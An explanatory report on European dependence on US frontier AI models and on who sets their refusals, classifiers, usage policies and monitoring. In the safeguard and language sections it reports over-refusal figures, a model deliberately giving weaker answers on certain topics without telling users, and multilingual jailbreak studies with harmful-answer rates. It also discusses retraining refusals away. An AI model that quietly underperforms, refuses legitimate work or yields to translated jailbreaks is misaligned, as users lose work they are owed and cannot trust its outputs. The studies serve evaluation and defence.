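# European dependence on US frontier AI models and who decides their safety limits

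## Europe's use of US AI models and the question of who sets their limits

European governments and EU institutions increasingly rely on AI models trained by US companies. Officials use them to draft and summarize documents, and some states have brought them into schools. The company that trains a model teaches it to decline certain requests, writes rules about what customers may use it for, and can change or withdraw it. The firm that hosts the model, the US government, EU law and the public body that uses it can each add restrictions.

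The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, is one such user. Its staff write briefings, summarize documents and produce code with GPT@EC, a chat service that the European Commission runs for its own officials and shares with other EU bodies. According to a data protection notice (EDPS, 2026), staff may use the service in investigations and enforcement as well as office administration. Users choose the model. OpenAI's models run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, the French company Mistral hosts its own, and others run on Amazon's cloud or the Commission's servers.

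When an OpenAI model on GPT@EC refuses a question from an EDPS investigator, the refusal may come from the Commission's controls or from the model itself. The Commission runs the AI Safety Scanner on its own machines to check every prompt and answer for abusive or harmful content, and the cloud provider's own abuse monitoring is off. The EDPS also has guidelines for its staff and forbids them to use GPT@EC for fully automated decisions that significantly affect individuals. European institutions set these limits, but the scanner can only block requests and answers. It cannot make the model answer something that OpenAI trained it to refuse. The privacy notice covers personal data and does not discuss that training. If the refusal came from the model itself, OpenAI decided it, and the investigator's practical remedy is to pick a different model.

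Here, "behavioral limits" means the training, filters, usage rules, contracts and conditions of access that restrict what a model will do for a user. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time, so a model can lose that status as better ones appear. GPT-4o, the only model covered by the European Ombudsman's *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* (2025), was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in 2024 but is far from one now. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters others can download, run and alter.

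The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines a provider as one that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. In the example, OpenAI is the provider of the model and the EDPS is a deployer. The Commission is harder to classify. It assembled GPT@EC and offers it under its own name, so it may well count as the provider of the service, even though it trained none of the OpenAI models the service uses.

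The European Parliament's archive shows that a deployer can control what a US model reads and how it is told to answer. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that the Parliament was using its Claude model in a public chatbot for official documents going back to 1952 (Euronews, 2024). *Future-proofing archives in the digital age* (Delépine, 2025), written from inside the Parliament's Archives Unit, explains how the system works. For each question, it retrieves 10 results from a keyword search and 20 from a search by meaning, ranks them again, and passes at most eight to the model. The unit wrote the standing instructions, added guardrails, and set the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes its answers as predictable as possible.

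The Parliament decided much less about the model's values. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, obtained internal documents and published extracts in *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025). In these documents, the Parliament reasoned that the chatbot's answers would respect the UN's human rights declaration because Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a set of written principles that Anthropic chose. The Parliament had no contract with Anthropic and reached Claude through Amazon's model marketplace, under a cloud contract that the Commission holds.

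The documents support the claim that the Parliament took Anthropic's principles on trust and had no agreement with the company through which to change them. ICCL went further and concluded, "The Parliament is not in control. Amazon is." That seems too strong for the tool as a whole, because the archivists configured much of it and also tried Amazon's own Titan model, so they had at least one alternative.

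### Three meanings of sovereignty

European politicians usually discuss this dependence as a matter of digital sovereignty, a term that conflates three things. Control over data means a public body decides who may read, store and reuse what its staff type in. Assured access means no outsider can cut the body off from a model it depends on. Authority over behavior means the body can decide, or at least change, what the model will and won't do.

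The control EU institutions have secured is mostly over data. When the European Commission (2024) launched GPT@EC, Johannes Hahn, then the commissioner for administration, said its value lay partly in "knowing that we control access to Commission information". According to the EDPS notice, the cloud companies process prompts only in memory and store nothing, their contracts bar them from viewing prompts or answers, and nobody trains models on the material. The Parliament switched off built-in AI features on its devices in early 2026, and Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* linked the decision to worries about foreign companies handling sensitive information.

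The Ombudsman's record describes use as restricted to "in-house LLMs" (large language models), yet the only model it lists is GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud. The description makes sense if "in-house" refers to where the information stays, but not if it refers to who built the model or who can change it.

The same interpretation of sovereignty appears in Germany. OpenAI (2025) and the German software company SAP announced a public-sector service "to ensure sovereignty", hosted by SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud on Microsoft Azure technology. The announcement promises strict standards for data sovereignty, security and law. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, adds operational resilience, which comes closest to assured access. On model behavior, the announcement quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman on "German values of trust and safety" but describes no mechanism by which a German ministry could change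 what the model refuses.

Control over data does not protect users against a model being withdrawn. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the US order after which Anthropic switched off its top models worldwide in June 2026. European users would have lost access to those models even if all of these safeguards had worked perfectly.

A public body that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines can keep using it whatever the developer does next, but the model keeps the refusals the developer trained into it. Changing them takes further training, and few administrations do any. The European Commission's translation department is one that has. In July 2026, according to Slator, it released a model built from Mistral's open Mixtral 8x7B and trained on multilingual data from the EU institutions. The department wanted better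 terminology and better coverage of the 24 official languages, not different refusals, though further training can change those as well.

The emphasis on data is probably reasonable for most office work. An official who asks a model to shorten a briefing will rarely meet a refusal, while a leak of confidential files would hurt any institution. The case for authority over model behavior is strongest where legitimate public work resembles misuse, as when a cybersecurity agency looks for ways to break into software or an investigator handles extremist material. In such cases, a limit that a company wrote for the general public can block an official's legitimate request.

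### The main parties

A small number of organizations hold the access and the authority that European users lack, or are trying to get some of it back:

- Anthropic and OpenAI, the US labs that recur most in European public-sector deals, train the Claude and GPT models and write the limits on them.
- The US Commerce Department can restrict who abroad may use US technology; it imposed the June restriction on Anthropic and, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported, later lifted it.
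- The European Commission enforces the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) and is also a customer of theirs.
- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this supervising, has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, by the official count in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.
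- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.
- Mistral, based in Paris, is the company that Europeans name most often as their alternative.

### Who uses what, and on which contracts

EU bodies mostly reach US models through general cloud purchasing. The EDPS and the Ombudsman each have a service-level agreement with the Commission, which deals with the cloud companies. In June 2026, the journalist Luca Zorloni asked the Commission for its contracts with the developers of the models in GPT@EC. The files that Zorloni (2026) received include a direct cloud contract from 2020 and several order forms for "software products, maintenance and support" under a framework contract. Judging by their titles, the Commission bought at least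 part of the service through ordinary IT contracts and order forms, one of which dates from two years before ChatGPT's release. An agency that wanted OpenAI to relax a refusal would have to go through the Commission and then Microsoft.

EU institutions can also use US models through a consultancy. EU staff representatives objected in the Staff Committee's *Use of artificial intelligence tools in recruitment procedures* (2026) to a tool for EPSO, the office that recruits EU civil servants. Accenture is reportedly building it on an Anthropic model. The staff union USF (2026) added that the tool has to handle more than 170,000 applicants, that it scores and ranks them, and that the Commission has ring-fenced candidates' data. Both documents rely on the same Euractiv article of June 2026, so they are not independent evidence. If the article is right, this use matters more than drafting memos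 because the model's output affects who gets hired.

National governments more often deal with OpenAI directly. OpenAI (2026) listed education, startup and skills partnerships in Estonia, Greece, Ireland and Slovakia, and data-center projects in Germany and Norway. It also named CRUI, the conference of Italian university rectors, in connection with its education program, and mentioned a memorandum with the UK government "to accelerate AI adoption" when it announced the Greek partnership. These lists come from the vendor, and a "partnership" may be anything from a nationwide rollout to a training scheme.

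Malta's deal is the most far-reaching. Every citizen and resident who finishes a short course on AI gets a year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, and about 574,000 people are eligible. OpenAI presents the scheme as fitted to Malta's own priorities. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* was more skeptical. It pointed out that the subscriptions would cost about $130 million at retail prices, that OpenAI has not disclosed what Malta pays, and that the government has not said who pays in the second year. It also noted that no one has published the full terms on which OpenAI processes and stores people's prompts, so on the public record Malta cannot show even the control over data that the EU institutions have. The French AI researcher Pierre-Carl Langlais compared the offer to the free credits that cloud companies use to lock in customers. Estonia was more careful and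 opened talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic when it announced its program for schools.

Some use happens without any government contract. Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues (2026) found that adoption often starts with employees using commercial tools informally. Their study for the Commission's research center, *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations*, draws on interviews and case studies and describes "shadow AI", where staff switch between official and outside tools depending on which is more convenient. Any inventory of contracts therefore understates the dependence.

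The European Parliament is trying to bring its staff's use of AI in-house with a platform called the EPGenAI Hub. About 2,100 people there, roughly a fifth of staff, use AI every day, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*. In November 2026, Kitson (2026) reported in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* that the platform was still in development. Confidential material is to stay on internal infrastructure, while commercial models will remain available for less sensitive tasks.

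These are the US models behind the main arrangements, and where they run:

| Public body or country | US models | Where they run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS | OpenAI models, through GPT@EC | Microsoft Azure | EDPS |
| European Ombudsman | GPT-4o, through GPT@EC | Microsoft Azure, in European data centers | European Ombudsman |
| European Parliament, archive | Claude | Amazon Bedrock | ICCL |
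| European Parliament, EPGenAI Hub (in development) | ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet; Llama and GPT-OSS | Outside hosts for the first two; Parliament's own systems for the others | The Next Web |
| EPSO, recruitment (reported) | An Anthropic model | Amazon Web Services | USF |
| Germany, public sector (launch planned for 2026) | OpenAI models | Delos Cloud, on Azure technology | OpenAI |
| Malta, all residents | ChatGPT Plus | OpenAI's own service | Emerging Europe |
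| Estonia, 20,000 secondary students | ChatGPT Edu | OpenAI's own service | Emerging Europe |

### How far behind the European alternative is

The table covers only US models, so it does not show their market share. The Parliament's planned menu is a better indicator, because the institution has political reasons to prefer European suppliers. Four of the five models The Next Web named are American. Even the three that will run on the Parliament's own systems include two American models, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, alongside the European Mistral Small. The Parliament's press service said the selection is under review, and that open-source and European models are becoming available through cloud providers the Commission recently contracted.

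*Data dive* (Adshead, 2026) describes an industry-wide "$2tn revenue chasm" that state-led industrial policy in the EU and UK would have to bridge. Revenue affects who can pay for the next model, though it is a poor guide to a model's quality.

Public bodies' choices give only indirect evidence of how US and European models compare in quality. The Next Web described ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, which are hosted outside the Parliament, as more powerful than the models hosted inside it, which include Mistral's. This exaggerates the gap between the best American and French models because it compares large commercial services with models small enough for an institution to run itself. The translation department's choice of Mixtral 8x7B, a 2023 model, is weak evidence for a similar reason, since it probably reflects what a translation service can afford to retrain. ENISA's choice is stronger evidence.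 Cost and ease of hosting matter little in a test of what the strongest models can do to computer networks, and both of the models it was testing came from US labs.

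## How a model's limits are set, and which of them a European government can change

When a model refuses an official's request, the cause can be any of seven layers of control. The provider chooses the training data, trains the model to follow written principles, and runs separate programs that screen requests. Either the provider or the customer writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. The provider also writes a usage policy, checks the identity of customers who want special access, and monitors use for abuse. Which of these layers a European government can change depends mostly on how it obtains the model.

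Anthropic visibly separated these layers on June 9, 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model at the same price with different limits. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which came with new screening programs for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic runs with the US government. Anthropic also planned a third configuration for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes the same pairing, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was still available only to vetted partners.

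### What each layer does

The provider chooses the training data long before release, and only more training can revise that choice in a finished model. As a safety measure, Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, a later model, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Customers heard about that omission, but they usually hear little else about how a model was trained. Anthropic did not disclose the training data or methods behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

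Next, Anthropic tunes the model toward its constitution, which the European Parliament took on trust for its archive chatbot. Customers can read such a document, but it describes what the company was aiming for, and only testing shows what the training achieved. This layer changes when the provider releases a new version, though a customer can delay the change by choosing a fixed snapshot of the model. Anthropic commits on its *Claude Fable 5* page to keeping that model available until at least June 9, 2027.

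Most of the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for possible misuse and stop the main model from answering. At launch they covered cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competitor). Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered those requests instead, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

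A provider can retune classifiers at any time without changing the model, and Anthropic said at launch that it would do so. It had set them cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions, but the effect was concentrated in certain kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the testing company Vals AI had nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions refused. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators counted refusals on about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. An office that runs the model inside an automated process could easily miss the switch.

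At launch, Anthropic made Fable 5 give weaker answers to questions about building frontier models, such as how to design training infrastructure, without switching models or informing the user. According to Data Science Dojo's summary of Anthropic's safety documentation, this affected about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. A European lab trying to build a rival to the US models would likely be among them.

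Customers have the most control over the system prompt. Anthropic writes and publishes the one for its own chat apps, and can edit it overnight. When its tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 found weaknesses in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and in some areas of child safety, Anthropic largely dealt with them by updating the prompt on claude.ai. A public body that builds its own service writes its own prompt, as the Parliament's archivists did. That gives it control over tone, sources and scope, though no system prompt can switch off a classifier. Anthropic's fix probably doesn't apply to such a service unless the public body writes an equivalent.

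The usage policy applies to the customer, not the model. The provider writes it and can replace it by publishing a new version. It has good reason to tell customers about changes, since it wants to hold them to the new terms. The policy can't block a request by itself, so the provider enforces it through the other layers and by closing accounts. Customers who buy through a cloud company, as the Parliament did, may have no agreement with the provider under which they could ask for an exception.

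Identity checks determine which set of limits a customer gets. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to organizations that have passed one of its verification programs, such as the Cyber Verification Program. The company sets the criteria and can revise them, though it said it would expand access "in consultation with the US government". It did not mention consulting any European government. Applicants can at least tell which limits apply to them, because they either get the model or don't.

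Monitoring is the layer that changed most in June. Some business customers had "zero data retention" agreements, under which nobody kept their prompts or the model's answers. With the launch, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on Mythos-class models (its term for models at this level of capability) be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a prompt submitted in the hope that one gets through. Employees could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing, and a log recorded every access.

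An EU body that wanted Fable 5 in June would have had to give up the kind of no-storage terms that cover GPT@EC.

Business customers got much of this changed within three months. On September 1 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic still runs the automated systems that analyze the traffic, but they send warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) credits more than 100 customers, including every systemically important US bank, with helping to design it. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

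The system reached public beta in late November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the cloud company runs this layer of safeguards on Amazon's Bedrock service and in Google-managed deployments, and that the alerts contain neither prompts nor answers. Anthropic says none of the options changes how the model behaves. Customers regained control over their data, which is also what European institutions have mostly sought, but they gained no more say over what the model refuses. It probably matters that the customers Anthropic named were mostly large American companies.

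### Five ways to use a model

A ministry can add restrictions to a model however it gets the model, as the Commission does with its AI Safety Scanner, but loosening existing ones is harder. The table shows who can loosen or rewrite each layer in five common arrangements, assuming that the first three use a US lab's closed model.

| Layer | Provider's own service | US cloud region in Europe | Locally operated sovereign cloud | Downloaded open-weight model | European provider's model |
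|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | US lab | US lab | US lab | Developer; ministry can train further | European company |
| Written principles | US lab | US lab | US lab | Developer; ministry can retrain | European company |
| Screening programs | US lab | US lab, sometimes with the cloud company | US lab, perhaps with the local operator | Ministry | European company |
| System prompt | US lab in its chat app; otherwise ministry | Ministry | Ministry or local operator | Ministry | Company in its chat app; otherwise ministry |
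| Usage policy | US lab | US lab and cloud company | US lab and local operator | Developer, through the license | European company |
| Identity checks | US lab | US lab and cloud company | Probably US lab | Usually none | European company |
| Monitoring and retention | US lab; customer may hold the data | Cloud company; customer may hold the data | Probably local operator | Ministry | European company |

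The sovereign-cloud column is the least certain because it is based largely on Germany's planned service on SAP's Delos Cloud, and the announcement of that service leaves most of these points open. The last column assumes that the European company also hosts the model. If the ministry downloads the company's open weights instead, the second-to-last column applies.

A ministry that wants to fix security flaws in its software might ask a model to find them. The request is legitimate, but it looks a lot like an attacker's.

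On Anthropic's own service, Fable 5's classifiers would probably have passed the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that customers at every access level can use it to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the finished files that vendors ship, because attackers more often work from those. A ministry can therefore use Opus 5 to check software it wrote, but not a program it bought without the source code. To check that program, its next step is to apply for Mythos 5. If the ministry had used Fable 5 under the June rules, an outside company would have kept a description of its unrepaired weaknesses for 30 days.

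The model gives the same answer in a US provider's European cloud region because its training is the same, but a different company holds the log. To use Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, a customer has to turn on a mode in which Amazon keeps prompts and answers within its own systems for human safety review and doesn't have to share them with Anthropic. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, HKU SPACE's copy of Amazon's announcement, describes this mode and an offer of zero retention to some customers for internal use until the end of 2026. Using a data center in Frankfurt keeps the list of flaws in Germany, but the company that runs it is still subject to US law.

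With a sovereign cloud, the source code and the list of flaws stay with a local operator. For this request that is a real gain, because the list would be very useful to an attacker. But if the model refuses, the operator can't retrain it. The ministry would have to persuade OpenAI, or whichever lab built the model, to allow the request, and it's unclear whether a lab would extend a special-access program to a cloud it doesn't run.

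With a downloaded open-weight model, nobody outside the ministry sees the request and no outside classifier screens it. The model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, and these can be broad. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested models on harmless requests phrased like harmful ones, which roughly resemble those in a software audit. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of them in one set and 45.1% in another. The true rates are probably lower, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

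The ministry could retrain the refusals with less work than it might expect. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026), a paper largely from the Polish state research institute NASK, describes retraining versions of Meta's Llama models whose refusals others had removed. Fewer than 35,000 examples were enough to teach the models to refuse again in 12 European languages, with very little loss on a test of general knowledge. The aim was to make refusals cover more languages, but a ministry could use the same kind of training to make them narrower and leave room for audits. Changing a model this way can bring legal duties under the AI Act. Skill at the task is a bigger obstacle, because a model small enough to run in-house will probably find fewer flaws than the ones ENISA chose to test.

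A European provider such as Mistral would give the ministry a supplier under EU law that it could press directly, but the company would still set the limits. Mistral's models may well be looser, since its Nemo model gave more harmful answers than any other popular open model Krasnodębska and colleagues tested. If so, they would be more likely to answer an audit request, but also more likely to answer requests the ministry doesn't want its staff to make.

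### Do safeguards hold in every European language?

Small open-weight models often apply their limits differently depending on the language an official writes in. Krasnodębska and colleagues wrote a test of 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages, 100 for each of 14 kinds of harm. Two safety models graded the answers, and a third settled disagreements. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the English requests, 2.3% of the Polish, 13.0% of the Czech, 33.7% of the Slovenian and 34.6% of the Latvian. The 70-billion-parameter version did much better, with rates from 0.4% in German to 7.4% in Slovenian.

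The retraining closed most of the gap. After training on all 12 languages in equal amounts, the larger model gave harmful answers 0.5% of the time on average, against 3.0% for Meta's own release. This somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the training and test questions came from the same automated process. Some of the retrained small models often stopped answering in the user's language, and the larger ones wrote less correctly, especially in languages with little training data. GPT-OSS-20B, the safest model tested, almost always refused in English, with the same sentence.

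Neuwinger and colleagues at ETH Zurich translated 200 harmful requests into up to 60 languages and put them to current open-weight models. Olmo 3.1, an American model, gave harmful answers to none of the English originals but to 13.7% of the translations. The rate for Apertus 70B, a Swiss model, rose from 8.5% in English to 13.0% in translation, while the rate for Llama 3.3 fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. Many of the 60 languages aren't European, so the averages are weak evidence about Dutch or Danish. They do show that a good score in English doesn't reliably predict how a model behaves in other languages.

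Among the large commercial models, the safety gap between languages seems to have mostly closed. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test, MultiJail, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, collecting 81,900 answers in ten languages. The models gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in languages with little training data and 22.2% of the time in those with plenty. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the difference was within one percentage point.

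*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study and harder to summarize. It ran 61 configurations of closed models through the same test and collected 1.9 million answers. Of these configurations, 22 were least safe in English, including all 16 of xAI's Grok and two of the five of Claude, while OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Human checks suggest the pattern is real, since Grok gave detailed help in English and short refusals in other languages.

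MultiJail's only European languages are English and Italian, so neither study can rule out a safety gap in Latvian in a frontier model. A joint exercise by government AI institutes, including those of the EU, France and the UK, can't either, because its only European languages were English and French. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the exercise, which tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Safeguards in other languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results and were weakest against attempts to trick the model out of its rules. The institutes ran each test once and meant the exercise mainly as a trial of methods.

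A safeguard can also fail by refusing too much, but the European results on this are good. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 open-ended medical questions per language. None refused a question in English, German or Spanish, and the only refusal in Portuguese came from GPT-5.4.

A frontier service probably applies much the same limits to an official writing in German or French as to one writing in English. A small open-weight model may not apply the same limits in Slovenian. A Slovenian ministry that runs such a model on its own machines controls the safeguards, but it also has to test them in Slovenian.

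### Does the developer's country show in the answers?

A provider's choices can also affect the answers a model does give, such as a summary of a border dispute or a ranking of policy options. Evidence on whether models favor their developer's country is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things.

To find the stage at which such a preference enters, Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, compared seven open-weight models before and after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to respond. Each model read short accounts of disputes with different countries filled in and chose which side had acted more justifiably. Excluding one model with unusual results, the models were close to neutral before post-training. Afterwards, all three Western models had moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models had moved toward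 it. Alibaba's Qwen went from roughly even to about 18 to 1 in China's favor.

This is suggestive, but the sample is small, and six out of seven could be chance. The models all had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the main measure was attitude to China, which is little evidence of whether an American model favors Washington over Brussels. Mistral, the one European model, oddly leaned against France when asked in English and toward it in French. But it rarely gave a usable answer in English, so that comparison is shaky.

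The developer's country made little difference to models' positions on United Nations votes. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) placed models on the same scale as governments. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet were farther from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council, and the permanent member closest to China's DeepSeek was France. A likely explanation is that models learn the humanitarian and multilateral language common in UN resolutions and tend to produce answers consistent with it.

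Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models two standard surveys of moral and social values and compared their answers with thousands from people. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese changed this only slightly. Changing supplier evidently doesn't guarantee different values. The study did not include Europeans or European models, so we can only guess whether Mistral's models would fit Europe better.

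The wording of a request can matter as much as the supplier. Chupilkin (2026) found in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* that the language of the prompt alone shifted how far three models agreed with pro-Russian or pro-Ukrainian statements. A Baltic ministry whose staff work in more than one language could get different accounts of the war from the same system. In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), models judged the same policy differently depending on which country endorsed it, and Google's Gemini marked some proposals down heavily even on an economic question. Officials can test for this bias fairly easily, whoever supplies the model, by taking the country names out of a proposal, asking again and comparing the two answers.

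## US government pressure on the limits that AI companies set

Congress has passed no law on what AI models must refuse or allow, but the federal government still influences those limits. It is a large customer that can choose its suppliers and exclude one on security grounds, and it can investigate what companies promise consumers. In 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, tried to make Anthropic give up two of its limits and excluded the company when it refused. For Europeans, the main question is whether such pressure affects only US government contracts or also changes the model they buy.

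### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Defense Department has had Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The most detailed public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene during use. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and they cannot affect the model's answers. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Those two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could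 not directly see how the military used the model.

Government customers could sometimes get limits loosened just by asking. In 2025 Anthropic's model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

In fall 2025, while discussing a new deployment of Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the department told Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance.

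On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services. He met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the wording. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

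Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. The formal letter arrived on March 4. That morning the department's lead negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

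The department relied on two procurement laws, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The first lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. Both laws concern what the US government buys, so neither gives it power over Claude when a European ministry buys it.

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, one for each law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no legal basis for the wider ban on contractors. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined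 in April to pause the designation under the 2018 law and upheld it two to one on September 25.

The courts applied different statutes and also disagreed about how much weight to give the government's fear that Anthropic would tamper with Claude. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Changing the model means training a new one, which the department tests before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a future version. Lin gave this little weight because the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, found the same fear reasonable. *Federal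 court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform authorized tasks.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as written with hostile states in mind and covering sabotage and similar manipulation, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the full court for a rehearing. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

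The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, while Lin's ruling against the government-wide ban and the wider boycott still stands.

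The designation affected the Pentagon's choice of suppliers much more than it affected Anthropic's limits. By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic, its technology chief estimated. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but it kept both prohibitions. In the same period, it tightened the limits on its commercial models with the launch of Fable 5. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic, and by mid-April the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying its Mythos model, according to news reports.

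### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own classified deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It claimed the same two red lines in *Our agreement with the Department of War* and said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies. Google followed in April. Its contract is classified, so public information about the terms comes mainly from an anonymous source quoted by The Information, whose account Engadget summarizes in *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

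| | Anthropic's last position | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Most military and intelligence uses | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, in line with named laws | Should not serve domestic mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | May not independently direct weapons where law or department policy requires human control | Should not serve autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
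| Technical safeguards | Trained into the model; no control after deployment | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

OpenAI added its surveillance clause a few days after the original Pentagon deal, following a weekend of criticism, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Agreement to Prohibit Domestic Surveillance*. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* had argued that the company's claim to have ruled out mass surveillance was "misleading at best."

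The weapons clause is probably the weaker of the two. It requires human control only where law or department policy already requires it. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post written with advice from a national security lawyer, found that only department policy regulates autonomous weapons specifically. The department can therefore relax OpenAI's limit by rewriting its own policy. In June the president ordered Hegseth to update that policy within 90 days.

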